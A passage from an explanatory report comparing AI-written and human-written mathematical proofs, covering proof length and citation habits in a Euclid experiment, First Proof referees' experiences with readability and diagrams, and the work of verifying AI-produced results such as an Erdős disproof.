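Some of these complaints were measurable in the Euclid experiment. The human proofs, in Thomas Heath's English translation, average 314 words, while Claude Opus 4.6's averaged 568 and Claude Fable 5.1's averaged 702. About 40% of the AI citations were to definitions, common notions and postulates, compared with 13% in the human proofs. The models tended to rebuild an argument from the foundations where a human author would cite a later theorem.

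This style probably makes single steps easier to check, since a definition is easier to apply correctly than an advanced theorem. But it gives the reader more steps and fewer familiar reference points, which makes it harder to see the overall strategy and reject a bad one from its outline. The experiment compared how people and models write proofs, not how many errors referees miss, so it didn't test this. Models' proofs also aren't always long, and GPT-6 Astra's averaged only 375 words.

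First Proof's referees had mixed experiences. They found one solution so pedantic that they lost the train of thought, and one proof's overview was misleading even though the details were correct. No solution to the Möbius band problem included a diagram, which mathematicians in that field normally need to check a construction.

Even a readable proof takes work to check. *One-Sided Verification* cites the mathematician Henry Cohn's warning that releasing unverified AI solutions can shift that work onto other researchers. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026, people had to verify the proof and clean it up, although the final version was readable. On First Proof's Problem 1, the referees thought ChatGPT's exposition was perhaps slightly better than a typical human solution's.
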